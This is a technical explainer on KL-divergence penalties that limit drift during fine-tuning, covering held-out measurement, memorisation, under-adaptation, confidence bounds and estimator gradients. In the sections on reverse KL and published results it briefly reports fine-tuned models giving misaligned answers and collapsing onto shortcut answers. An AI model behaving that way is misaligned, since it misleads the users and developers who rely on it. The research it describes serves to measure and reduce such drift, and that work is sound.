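# Testing whether a fine-tuning penalty reduces the drift it targets: held-out measurement, memorisation and under-adaptation

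## Fine-tuning penalties and three explanations of a low drift score

Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned from a very large body of text, using a smaller dataset such as medical questions or programs in one language. The target task is what the new data is meant to teach. Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the model's earlier abilities, and it can badly damage those abilities. In *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-8B on financial questions raised its accuracy on such questions from 70.5% to 72.3%, but its average over five general benchmarks (science, general knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction-following) fell from 81.0 to 23.7.

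One common countermeasure is a penalty, or regulariser, that grows as the model moves away from its earlier self. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, the reference model, and trains the other copy on a sum of two terms:

total loss = task loss + λ × divergence between the trained model and the reference model

The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from the reference model. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) gives this objective for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, writing the weight as β, and notes that β = 0 removes the penalty. If λ is very large, the reference model itself minimises the objective, so the divergence is zero and the model learns nothing. In reinforcement learning, training raises a reward instead of lowering a loss, so Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtracts the penalty, writing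 the objective as the reward minus λ times the divergence.

The reference model is usually the model before fine-tuning, but not always. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses a snapshot frozen after one epoch (one pass over the data). *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses the best model so far, because a penalty toward the original base model made performance deteriorate quickly. A model can therefore have a low divergence from a later snapshot and still be considerably far from the original.

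Drift here means how far the trained model's outputs or internal features have moved from the reference model's on a stated set of inputs. A training log records drift on the inputs that the penalty uses, where it usually ends up low with a reasonable λ. The model may still have drifted on other inputs.

### KL divergence in both directions

The divergence is most often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. For two such distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

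KL(P || Q) = Σ P(z) · ln( P(z) / Q(z) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens z. This is an average of log-ratios, and the distribution written first supplies the weights. It is zero only when P and Q are identical. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, which is one reason why "KL distance", as Lambert points out, is a colloquialism.

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The trained model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. Forward KL puts the reference model first:

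KL(reference || trained) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

Reverse KL puts the trained model first:

KL(trained || reference) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The gap widens if training goes further. With "yes" at 0.99 and "no" at 0.01, forward KL is 1.61 and reverse KL only 0.64. If "no" disappears, forward KL goes to infinity, while reverse KL rises only to ln 2, about 0.69. Reverse KL therefore stays small even when the model loses an answer that the reference model gave half the time. *ARMOR* describes how a model can collapse onto a narrow set of shortcut answers with little penalty, provided the reference model also produced those answers sometimes. Its experiments used reverse KL as the penalty and tracked forward KL to catch this.

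Reverse KL is larger in the opposite case. If the reference model gives "no" a probability of only 0.01 and the trained model raises it to 0.5, reverse KL is 1.61 and forward KL is 0.64. Forward KL is therefore more sensitive to the loss of old behaviour, while reverse KL is more sensitive to new behaviour that the reference model hardly ever showed. This makes a drift score hard to interpret unless it is reported with the direction of the KL.

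It also needs a unit. To score a dataset, researchers compute the KL at each token position, then combine the results in different ways. Kaplan and colleagues average over the positions in a response. *Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026), a paper on removing selected knowledge from a model, sums over them. For the same two models and a text of a hundred tokens, the sum is a hundred times the average.

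### What a penalty compares, and on which inputs

Penalties fall into three main families. An output penalty compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned and pretrained models assign to tokens, usually through KL divergence. A weight penalty compares their parameters. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) gives the standard form, (λ/2)·‖w − w₀‖², where w₀ denotes the pretrained weights. A feature penalty compares their internal activity. For example, AnchorTune, from *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (He and Hu, 2026), keeps the fine-tuned model's attention pattern (how much the last token draws on each earlier one) close to the pretrained model's.

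The families are related, but a low score in one does not carry over to another. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, use the standard result that links weights to outputs. For a small change Δθ in the weights,

forward KL ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the reference model's outputs are to each direction of change, on a chosen distribution of inputs. Two updates of equal length can thus cause very different drift: one runs along a sensitive direction, the other along a direction in which the outputs barely react. A plain weight penalty treats the two alike. Kaplan and colleagues compared the families on factual questions that a model could answer before fine-tuning and never met during it. With an output penalty the model ended at 91% accuracy on those questions. The weight-based alternatives, among them a plain squared distance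 and a version weighted by F, all ended between 78% and 84%, close to fine-tuning with no penalty.

Output and feature penalties also need inputs to run on, and there are three common choices.

Computing the penalty on the fine-tuning data itself takes the least extra work. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) add a reverse KL term on the same prompts that teach the new task. Each example then pulls the model both toward a new answer and back toward the old one. They report that a high weight on the KL term prevents forgetting but also prevents learning.

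The penalty can also be computed on a separate collection of inputs. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tune on new text and compute forward KL on "replay" text, which is either real pretraining data or text the model generated before fine-tuning. Wu and Zhou do the same with a retain set, the data whose knowledge should survive the unlearning. Other papers write "anchor set" or "reference set". Here, "penalty set" means any inputs the penalty uses in training, including the fine-tuning data where a method uses that.

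Reinforcement learning usually computes the penalty on the model's own samples. The model answers a prompt, and the penalty compares how probable that answer is under the trained model and under the reference model. The answers change as the model changes, so the model has no fixed set of answers to fit, although the prompts normally come from a fixed pool.

### Three ways to arrive at a low score

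Suppose a run ends with a low KL on its penalty set. The desired explanation is real control, meaning that the model learned the target task and its behaviour elsewhere stayed close to the reference model's.

Memorisation would also produce a low drift score. A large model can fit the reference model's outputs on a few hundred or a few thousand penalty examples, as it fits other training data, and still drift on similar inputs outside that set. Lambert reproduces a parallel result from reinforcement learning, an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) used one learned reward model for training and another for testing. Scores on both improved at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the training reward model no longer carried over to the test model.

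The third explanation is under-adaptation. The penalised model may have stayed close to the reference because it learned less of the target task. In the extreme case, a model whose weights are never updated has zero drift on every input.

Researchers need a held-out set to tell these explanations apart. Its inputs are drawn in the same way as the penalty set but never used in training. He and Hu ran one sampling procedure twice with different random seeds to get 500 prompt pairs for the regulariser and another 500, with no overlap, for evaluation. The table below contains invented numbers for four runs.

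| Run (invented data) | KL on penalty set | KL on held-out set | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 0.40 | 0.40 | 90% |
| Memorised | 0.02 | 0.38 | 90% |
| Under-adapted | 0.05 | 0.06 | 60% |
| Controlled | 0.05 | 0.07 | 89% |

The unpenalised run is the baseline. It also shows that the two sets are comparable, because its drift is 0.40 on both. Without that row, a high held-out drift score in another row could mean only that the held-out inputs were harder.

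The memorised run has the lowest penalty-set KL of the four, so anyone choosing by the training log would choose it. On held-out inputs, its drift is 0.38, almost as high as it would have been without the penalty. This run and the controlled one differ by only one point in target accuracy, too little to tell them apart, but held-out KL does distinguish them.

The under-adapted run, by contrast, matches the controlled run almost exactly on both KL values, and even looks slightly better on held-out data. The two runs differ clearly only in target accuracy, which is 60% for the under-adapted run and 89% for the controlled run.

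The controlled run passes on all three columns. Its held-out KL is slightly higher than its penalty-set KL, as expected, because training minimised KL only on the penalty set. The penalty-set column alone distinguishes the unpenalised run from the other three, but doesn't distinguish those three from each other.

Real runs can mix these patterns. A model that has partly memorised and partly under-adapted might score 0.02 on the penalty set, 0.20 on held-out inputs and 80% on the target task. The third row does not prove that the penalty only slowed learning, because an unpenalised run stopped at 60% accuracy might have drifted more than 0.06. Comparing penalised and unpenalised runs at equal accuracy tests this.

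Published results partly match the table's rows. In one setting of *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), a Qwen model gave misaligned answers 29.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. A KL penalty with a weight of 5 cut that to 3.6% but also lowered task accuracy from 99.9% to 87.6%. At a weight of 0.5, the model kept 99.2% accuracy but still gave misaligned answers 26.3% of the time. The fall in misaligned answers alone may therefore overstate the penalty's benefit. The loss of accuracy may be avoidable, though. In the same experiment, penalising only movement along a single internal direction tied to the unwanted trait cut misaligned answers to 6.5% without reducing accuracy.

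Kaplan and colleagues' result looks more like the bottom row. Their training data mixed facts the model could already recall with facts it could not. Under ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out facts of the first kind fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. With the KL penalty it fell by about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as it did without the penalty, within 1.5 points. These are accuracies rather than KL values, but they fit the same two columns, one for what should stay and one for what should change.

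Their paper also shows that under-adaptation depends on what counts as the target task. In another run, they updated only the attention layers, and the model kept 93% accuracy on held-out facts. It learned the question-and-answer format, scoring 95% on familiar facts in the training data, but learned only 1% of the new facts. The run succeeded if the aim was to teach the format, but it is an extreme case of under-adaptation (the third row of the table) if the aim was to teach the new facts.

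Learning less does not guarantee low drift, either. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on mathematical text and found that LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. Chavan and colleagues got a similar result when they added a reverse KL penalty on the response tokens to the financial fine-tuning described above. When they raised λ from 0 to 0.1, target accuracy dropped from 73.4% to 66.0%, and the average on the five general benchmarks dropped from 23.6 to 10.6. That run fits none of the rows in the table. The benchmark scores alone are not enough to tell whether the penalty failed to reduce drift on the financial data or reduced it there without protecting anything else.

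### When the code computes something else

All of this assumes that the logged number is the divergence defined in the paper, but a simple coding mistake can make them differ. PyTorch, the most common library for this work, takes the arguments of its KL function in the opposite order from the formula, so a programmer who copies the formula from left to right trains on the KL divergence in the wrong direction and gets no error message.

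Sampling can cause a subtler error. Summing over a full vocabulary at every position takes a lot of compute, so much reinforcement-learning code uses a shortcut that Lambert describes. It samples tokens from the trained model and subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's. In the yes/no example, a sampled "yes" gives 0.588 and a sampled "no" gives −1.609. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, these average to 0.368, the correct reverse KL. The estimate is right on average, even though single samples can be negative, but training on it does not necessarily reduce the true divergence. Such a mistake can go undetected throughout the table if the same faulty function fills both KL columns. An exact calculation, written separately from the training loss, guards against this.

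*Would this change your answer?* (2026) includes such a check, on Qwen3-8B trained to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour. Training applied a KL penalty on general chat data for 1% of samples. The exact KL over the full vocabulary on held-out transcripts was 0.03, roughly the change from compressing a model's weights to 4 bits, which is good evidence against memorisation. To attribute the low KL to the penalty, we would also want the KL of an unpenalised run on the same transcripts, the equivalent of the table's first row.

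### Held-out sets and shifted sets

A held-out set contains the same kind of inputs as the penalty set. If both consist of English chat, a low KL on the held-out set is not direct evidence of low drift on program code or Spanish. To test how far the penalty's effect reaches, researchers use a shifted set, which contains a different kind of input. Chavan and colleagues measured forward KL on WikiText-2, a corpus of general text that contains none of their task data. WikiText-2 is a shifted set for a penalty computed on financial questions.

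A theorem in *TMS* (2026) bounds the change in the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers. The change is at most the average of √(2·KL) over the same distribution of prompts, so the bound depends on the inputs. If the KL values in the invented table are for whole answers, the memorised run's 0.02 limits the change on its penalty set to 20 percentage points, and its 0.38 on held-out inputs limits the change there to 87 points, which is a weak guarantee. The theorem gives no usable limit for a shifted set until the KL is measured on that set.

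The two kinds of failure also need different fixes. High drift on held-out inputs suggests too few penalty examples, or too many passes over them. If drift is low on held-out inputs but high on shifted ones, the penalty works on inputs like those in the penalty set, but the set is too narrow, so more examples of the same kind would help little. Marek and colleagues used a broad penalty set when they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. They prompted the original model with only the start-of-text marker, and it generated clinical-trial reports, fairy tales and Python programs. A KL penalty on these texts almost entirely prevented drops in score on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks, none of which had supplied the penalty's inputs.

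## Theory: why a constraint met on its own data can fail on new data

A drift penalty acts much like a limit on drift. A model that minimises task loss plus λ times drift has the lowest task loss of any model with equal or lower drift, and a larger λ corresponds to a stricter limit. The developer wants the limit to hold on average over all inputs of a given kind, but training can only enforce it on the finite penalty set. Constraint generalisation is the problem of whether a limit met on a sample also holds on new data. Much of the work on it concerns fairness rules for classifiers, and the results apply to drift with few changes.

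### Why the penalty-set average is biased low

Suppose a developer measures drift in two models, each with a true average drift of 0.10, and keeps the one with the lower measurement. Because the penalty set is small, each model's measured drift is either 0.07 or 0.13, independently and with equal probability. The lower measurement is 0.13 only when both models score 0.13, which happens a quarter of the time, so on average it is 0.75 × 0.07 + 0.25 × 0.13 = 0.085. Measuring the chosen model on new inputs would still give 0.10 on average. With 20 such models, the lowest measurement would almost always be 0.07. Fine-tuning searches over vastly more settings of the weights, so the gap between measured and true drift can be much larger.

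The same argument works for penalised training in general. Write T(θ) for the task loss of a model with weights θ, D(θ) for its true average drift, and D̂(θ) for its average drift on the penalty set. Training picks the weights θ̂ that minimise T(θ) + λD̂(θ). For any weights fixed in advance, D̂(θ) equals D(θ) on average over random draws of the penalty set. The minimum over all weights can't exceed the value at any one of them, so

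average of [T(θ̂) + λD̂(θ̂)] ≤ minimum of [T(θ) + λD(θ)] ≤ average of [T(θ̂) + λD(θ̂)].

The task losses on the two sides cancel, so the average of D̂(θ̂) is at most the average of D(θ̂). The penalty-set figure is therefore too low on average or, at best, correct. This assumes that training reaches the minimum and that the penalty set is independent of the task data. It gives the direction of the bias but not its size. For inputs not used in training, θ̂ is a fixed model, so the average over them is an unbiased estimate of D(θ̂).

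*TMS* fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems in a run that gives an idea of how large the gap between training and held-out loss can get. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 0.42 on the training problems and 0.44 on held-out ones. After 5,000 steps, it was 0.04 on the training problems and 0.98 on held-out ones. This was the ordinary task loss, not a penalty, but a penalty computed repeatedly on one fixed set could show the same effect. The run also shows that a small gap early in training does not guarantee a small gap at the end.

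### Setting λ on separate data

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) gave an early general statement of the problem in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*. They asked whether a classifier that meets a fairness target on its training examples will still meet it in use, and answered "not quite". Their framework also covers churn, the share of decisions that change when a new classifier replaces an old one. Churn is closely related to drift, with the old classifier as the reference model.

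Their remedy splits the data into a training set and a validation set. One procedure adjusts the model's parameters on the training set, minimising the task loss plus a weighted sum of constraint violations. A second procedure adjusts the weights in that sum, called multipliers, which correspond to λ. It raises a multiplier when its constraint fails on the validation set. The validation examples influence the model only through these few multipliers, so the model has little opportunity to memorise them.

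For one version of the method, the researchers proved that with probability 1 − δ, the constraint values on the validation set differ from the true ones by less than

B · √[ (m · ln(10B′/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / 2n ],

where n is the number of validation examples, m the number of constraints, B the range of the constraint losses, B′ the largest absolute value of any loss, and ε a tolerance for imperfect optimisation. The number of weights in the model does not appear. When a single dataset serves both purposes, the corresponding bound contains a term for the complexity of the whole class of models, which can be huge for a neural network. With one constraint, B = B′ = 1, 400 validation examples, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.12. With ten constraints it gives 0.31.

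The experiments compared a simpler algorithm, which the theorem does not cover, with a baseline that used all of the same data for both purposes. Results were averaged over 100 random splits. In the table, a positive violation is the amount by which the worst constraint failed on test data, and a negative violation means every constraint held with a margin.

| Dataset | Test violation, one set | Test violation, two sets | Test error, one set | Test error, two sets |
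|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Business Entity Resolution | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult (income) | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Using separate data reduced violations on three of the four datasets but led to more errors. Some of the extra errors probably arose because the two-set method fitted the weights on only half the examples. In simulations with networks of 5, 10 and 100 hidden units, the benefit was greatest for the largest network, which could overfit the most.

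For a drift penalty, the recipe would be to take gradients on the penalty set, periodically measure drift on a second set, and raise λ whenever that drift exceeds the limit. If the model has fully memorised the penalty set, drift there is close to zero, and so is its gradient, so even a much larger λ changes little. The second set therefore reliably reveals memorisation, but using it to adjust λ does not always correct the problem. The theory of Cotter and colleagues has the same gap. It guarantees that validation violations are close to the true ones, but it guarantees that they are small only if the losses on the training set also generalise reasonably well.

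### Small constraint sets

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, ran companion experiments on seven datasets, with all constraints enforced on the training data. Generalisation was worst in a version of Business Entity Resolution, where a small neural network judges whether two descriptions refer to the same business. The network had to find at least 95% of true matches in each of 16 countries and meet three further constraints on chain and non-chain businesses. Across the variants of the researchers' main method, violations rose from between 0 and 0.095 on the training data to between 0.075 and 0.19 on the test data. One variant met every constraint on the training data but had a worst violation of 0.09 on the test data. If that violation was of a country's constraint, the model found 86% of true matches there instead of the required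 95%.

The researchers blamed small samples. The training set had 11,560 pairs, but some countries contributed very few. On the Adult dataset, one constraint used only 345 positive examples for training, 42 for validation and 179 for testing. One variant cut the worst violation there from 0.080 to 0.018 on the training data, but its test violation was 0.056, the same as with no constraint.

The reported violation is the worst of up to 19 noisy estimates, which tends to overstate the true worst case, so part of the test violation may be noise from small test sets. The constraints still reduced the test violation on Business Entity Resolution, where the unconstrained model's was 0.24.

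Constraints held much better on test data when the training sample was large. The case most relevant to drift is a search filter with 1.28 million training examples. In each of ten regions, the new classifier could lose at most 5% of the cases that the existing one got right. Without this constraint, the worst region exceeded the limit by 32 percentage points on test data. One constrained version met the limit exactly in training and exceeded it by 1.3 points on test data. Its test error was 32.4%, compared with 27.6% for the unconstrained model and 39.7% for the existing classifier, so preserving old behaviour reduced the improvement but did not eliminate it. The datasets also differ in their models and constraints, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of sample size. Still, the pattern fits the theory, and Cotter and colleagues advise practitioners to "plan to overfit the constraints"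 by training to a stricter limit than the one they need.

Fairness constraints often need labelled examples, which are expensive, but churn and KL drift can be computed from unlabelled inputs and the two models. A developer who computes a penalty on a few hundred prompts can therefore usually use many more.

### How much stricter the training limit should be

*Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) quantified the extra strictness. It showed that if training enforces a limit only on the sample average, the true average breaks the limit about half the time. A larger sample makes the violations smaller but no less frequent. This happens because, when meeting the limit reduces accuracy, training goes no further than it must. The sample average ends up exactly at the limit, and the true average is about equally likely to fall on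 either side.

The remedy is to require

sample average + z · s/√n ≤ limit,

where s is the standard deviation of the constraint values across examples and z comes from the normal distribution (1.645 for a 95% chance of success). With 400 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin is 1.645 × 0.2/20 = 0.016, so a developer who wants drift below 0.05 should train to about 0.034. This inequality is awkward to optimise directly. The researchers instead required the constraint to hold under every slight reweighting of the sample, which has nearly the same effect and suits standard training algorithms.

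In 100 repetitions on the Adult dataset, the plain constraint failed about half the time, as predicted, while the corrected one held at close to the chosen rate. Correcting the constraint to hold 95% of the time added about 2 percentage points of classification error. Multiple constraints need more care. If a developer sets ten independent limits, such as one per language, and each has a 95% chance of holding, all ten will hold only about 60% of the time.

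The proof assumes a smooth problem with a single best solution and far more data than parameters. A large language model with a penalty set of a few hundred prompts doesn't meet these conditions. Memorisation adds a bias that the margin doesn't account for, so the plain constraint would probably fail more than half the time, and 0.016 is better treated as the minimum margin. Xue and colleagues point out that splitting the data, as Cotter and colleagues did, doesn't let the user choose the probability of a violation. However, a separate set still works when the model has memorised its training data, which is the case that matters most here.

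### Bounds for replay

Replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the new training data, raises the same question. A low loss on the stored examples may not mean a low loss on the earlier tasks. Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, bounded the gap by

√( 2σ² · I / (stored examples + new examples) ).

Here σ measures how widely the loss varies, and I is the mutual information between the final weights and the training examples, or how much someone could learn about the examples from the weights. A model that has memorised its examples has a large I.

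This bound makes the cause of the gap clear but is hard to use. For a loss between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5. With σ at 0.5 and 10,000 examples, the bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 only if I is under 200 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural), or 0.02 nats per example. The weights of a large network could hold far more, nobody can measure I for such a network, and for some deterministic training methods I is infinite.

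The same paper therefore derives versions that use losses instead of weights. Examples are grouped in pairs, a coin flip decides which example in each pair is used for training, and the bound depends on how much information the two losses give about the coin flip. That information is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the bound can't grow without limit. In tests on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound was informative, even after the researchers corrupted some MNIST labels to cause overfitting. But computing it requires the losses on the unseen examples, and anyone who has those can estimate the gap directly by subtracting the average training loss from the average unseen loss.

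Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift and Dependence*, split the gap into two parts. One part arises because the network's internal features adapt to the particular examples in storage, so that these examples no longer look like typical ones from the earlier task. The other comes from the repeated use of the same examples, and shrinks with an effective sample size of

N = 1 / ( (T − 1)/m + 1/n ),

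where T is the number of tasks, m the number of stored examples per earlier task and n the number of new examples. With one earlier task, 500 stored examples and 100,000 new ones, N is only 498. Doubling the new data raises it to 499, while doubling the stored data raises it to 990. The size of the store thus sets a floor under the bound, of order √((T − 1)/m), that no amount of new data can remove.

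In a simulation with eight tasks, the measured gap levelled off as new data grew, and doubling the store lowered the plateau by a factor close to √2, as the formula predicts. The formula did not predict the effect of adding tasks. The average gap per task rose from 0.0045 with 2 tasks to 0.0156 with 16, although the sample-size factor alone implied a fall. Gong and colleagues attribute the rise to information about the examples building up in the weights over successive tasks. They describe the bound as "loose in constant but order-correct". For deep networks, a related worst-case bound was many orders of magnitude too loose, and they replaced part of it with an estimate, which removed the guarantee.

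Both papers study the loss on stored examples, not KL to a reference model. Their basic argument also applies to drift if the drift on each input has an upper limit. The argument suggests that a developer who finds a large gap should enlarge the penalty set, because more fine-tuning data won't close the gap. Neither paper gives a bound tight enough to certify a fine-tuned language model, and measuring drift on held-out data is a simpler way to do so.

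### How many held-out prompts are enough

The precision of a held-out measurement does not depend on the size of the model. Suppose that researchers give each prompt a drift score between 0 and 1, for example by counting any KL above 1 as 1. They draw n prompts independently and average the scores. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that

P( |sample average − true average| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

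Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √( ln(40) / (2n) ). For 400 prompts, this is √(3.69/800) = 0.068. So, with 95% confidence, the true average for a single model fixed before the measurement is within about 0.07 of the measured average.

That is precise enough for some comparisons but not others. In the invented table of the previous section, the memorised run's drift was 0.36 higher on held-out inputs than on the penalty set, a gap easily detected with 400 prompts. The held-out scores of the under-adapted and controlled runs differed by only 0.01, which is too small to detect with 400 prompts using this bound. A margin of 0.01 would take about 18,400 prompts. But Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread of scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 0.01 with 400 prompts. In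 either case n is the number of prompts, not tokens, because the tokens in a response depend on each other.

Suppose the researchers save 20 checkpoints during training and report the one with the lowest held-out drift. This brings back the bias from the start of the section, because they are again choosing the minimum of several noisy measurements. All 20 measurements now have to be accurate at once, so each is allowed only a twentieth of the 5% chance of error. The margin becomes √( ln(800) / 800 ) ≈ 0.091. Choosing among 20 checkpoints widens the margin only a little because the number of checkpoints enters the formula through its logarithm.

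Choosing λ is the same kind of selection, but the candidates are harder to count. A developer may try five values, look at the held-out drift, change the learning rate and try three more. Each decision depends on earlier results, so the candidates were not fixed in advance and the correction for 20 candidates does not strictly apply. Cotter and colleagues acknowledged that tuning on validation data can overfit too. A third dataset solves this problem. The penalty set supplies gradients, the second set guides the choice of λ and the checkpoint, and the third is used only once, to test the final model. The margin on the third set is again 0.07, however long the search was.

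Raw KL does not fit this calculation because it has no upper limit. Suppose that KL is 40 on one prompt in a thousand and 0.02 on the rest, so the true average is 0.06. A sample of 400 prompts has a 67% chance (0.999⁴⁰⁰) of missing every extreme case. Its average is then 0.02, and nothing in the sample shows that this is too low.

Researchers can either clip KL or use the bootstrap. Clipping KL at 1 makes Hoeffding's inequality valid, but only for the average of the clipped values, which is truly 0.021 in this example. Researchers should therefore report the share of prompts that hit the limit alongside a clipped score. The bootstrap uses raw KL. A program draws 400 prompts from the sample with replacement, computes their average, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. This needs no upper limit, but it is only approximate, and it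 can't account for values missing from the sample. In the 67% of cases where every sampled prompt has a KL of 0.02, the bootstrap range runs from 0.02 to 0.02.

### What a KL value allows

Suppose a developer now has a trustworthy KL value. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on behaviour. For any yes-or-no property of a response, such as whether it is a refusal or contains an error,

|rate under the trained model − rate under the reference model| ≤ √(KL/2).

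A KL of 0.02 nats per response gives √0.01 = 0.10, so no behaviour's frequency can change by more than 10 percentage points. The *TMS* theorem in the previous section gives a limit twice as large, because its proof includes a factor of two that is unnecessary for scores between 0 and 1. The inequality holds for both directions of KL, and its limit can be close to the actual change. When the trained model in the earlier example raised "yes" from 50% to 90%, reverse KL was 0.368, which gives a limit of 43 points for an actual change of 40.

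Pinsker's inequality uses the KL of whole responses, summed over tokens and averaged over responses from the model that comes first in the formula. If the logged KL is 0.02 nats per token and responses have 100 tokens, the KL per response is 2 nats and the limit is √1 = 1, or 100 percentage points, which rules out nothing. A reverse KL of 2 nats is enough for a behaviour that appears in 13.5% of the reference model's responses to appear in all of the fine-tuned model's responses, since ln(1/0.135) ≈ 2.

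Even 10 points may be too many when the behaviour is rare and harmful. For rare behaviours, a direct calculation gives a tighter bound than Pinsker's inequality. If the reference model shows a behaviour in 0.1% of responses, a reverse KL of 0.02 nats per response allows that rate to rise to at most about 1.2%, which is an increase of far less than 10 points but still twelvefold.

All these limits apply to averages over prompts. An average KL of 0.02 nats can come from 20 nats on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the rest, and behaviour on those rare prompts could change completely. Although KL is unbounded, researchers can still bound the average change. No rate can change by more than 100 percentage points, so they can cap √(KL/2) at 1 for each prompt without weakening the guarantee, and Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the capped values. If the capped values average 0.10 over 400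 held-out prompts, the average change in the rate of any behaviour is at most 17 percentage points with 95% confidence, provided that the KL for each prompt is accurate.

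## Derivations: whether the penalty's gradient reduces the divergence it names

A penalty affects training through its gradient, not its value. The gradient gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. A penalty can have the right value on average and still have the wrong gradient, in which case raising λ may not change the divergence in the formula. This problem arises mainly in reinforcement learning, where developers estimate reverse KL from samples, and they can settle much of it with algebra before training a model.

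### Three estimators of reverse KL

The estimators work on tokens sampled from the trained model. Let r be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained model's. Three formulas are in common use, under names that go back to a 2020 blog post by the researcher John Schulman:

k1 = −ln r

k2 = ½ · (ln r)²

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

k1 is the shortcut that Lambert describes, and it averages to the reverse KL. So does k3, because the extra part, r − 1, averages to zero over the trained model's samples. k2 is a different quantity that comes close to the reverse KL only when the models are similar.

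In the earlier yes/no example, the trained model assigns probability 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no", and the reference model assigns 0.5 to each, so r is 0.556 for "yes" and 5 for "no". k1 and k3 both average 0.368, the true reverse KL, while k2 averages 0.285.

k3 owes its popularity to two properties: it is never negative, and it varies little from sample to sample when the models are close. With the trained model at 0.55 instead of 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.1 for k1 and only 0.0007 for k3. The advantage does not last as the models move apart. At 0.9 the figures are 0.66 for k1 and 0.67 for k3. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, point out that k3's variance can even be infinite, and that its reputation as the better estimator depends on the two models being close.

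All of this concerns the estimators' values, and a loss function needs a good gradient.

### Differentiating an estimator as a loss

The reverse KL is an average, Σ π(y) · k(y), where π(y) is the trained model's probability for output y and k is k1 or k3. Changing the weights changes both factors. By the product rule, and because ∇π = π · ∇ln π,

gradient of the average = average of [ k · ∇ln π ] + average of [ ∇k ].

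The first part arises because changing the weights changes how often each output occurs, and the second because it also changes the value of k for a given output. Automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed, so a developer who adds a sampled estimator to the loss gets only the second part.

For k1, the second part is the average of ∇ln π, which is always zero because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are. It does not involve the reference model. A k1 loss therefore adds noise without pulling the model towards the reference model.

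For k2, the second part is the average of k1 · ∇ln π, which is the exact gradient of the reverse KL, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the reverse KL itself.

For k3, it is the average of (1 − r) · ∇ln π, which works out as the gradient of the forward KL.

The example makes this concrete. Let z be the model's logit for "yes", the number that the model converts into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When z rises, ln p for "yes" rises at a rate of 1 − p = 0.1, and the log-probability of "no" falls at a rate of 0.9. The gradients for each sampled token, with respect to z, are:

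| Estimator used as a loss | Sampled "yes" (90% of samples) | Sampled "no" (10% of samples) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.059 | 1.449 | 0.198 |
| k3 | 0.044 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Differentiating the two exact divergences gives 0.198 for the reverse KL and 0.4 for the forward KL, so the averages match the algebra.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, set out these three results and found k1 or k3 losses in several open-source projects and in published pseudocode. (They use "reverse KL" for what is here the forward KL.) The best-known case is GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which adds k3 to the loss. Tang and Munos describe its regularising effect as incidental, because it comes entirely from the r − 1 term, which Schulman added only to reduce variance. Without that term, k3 becomes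 k1 and the pull towards the reference model disappears, but the estimated value is correct on average either way.

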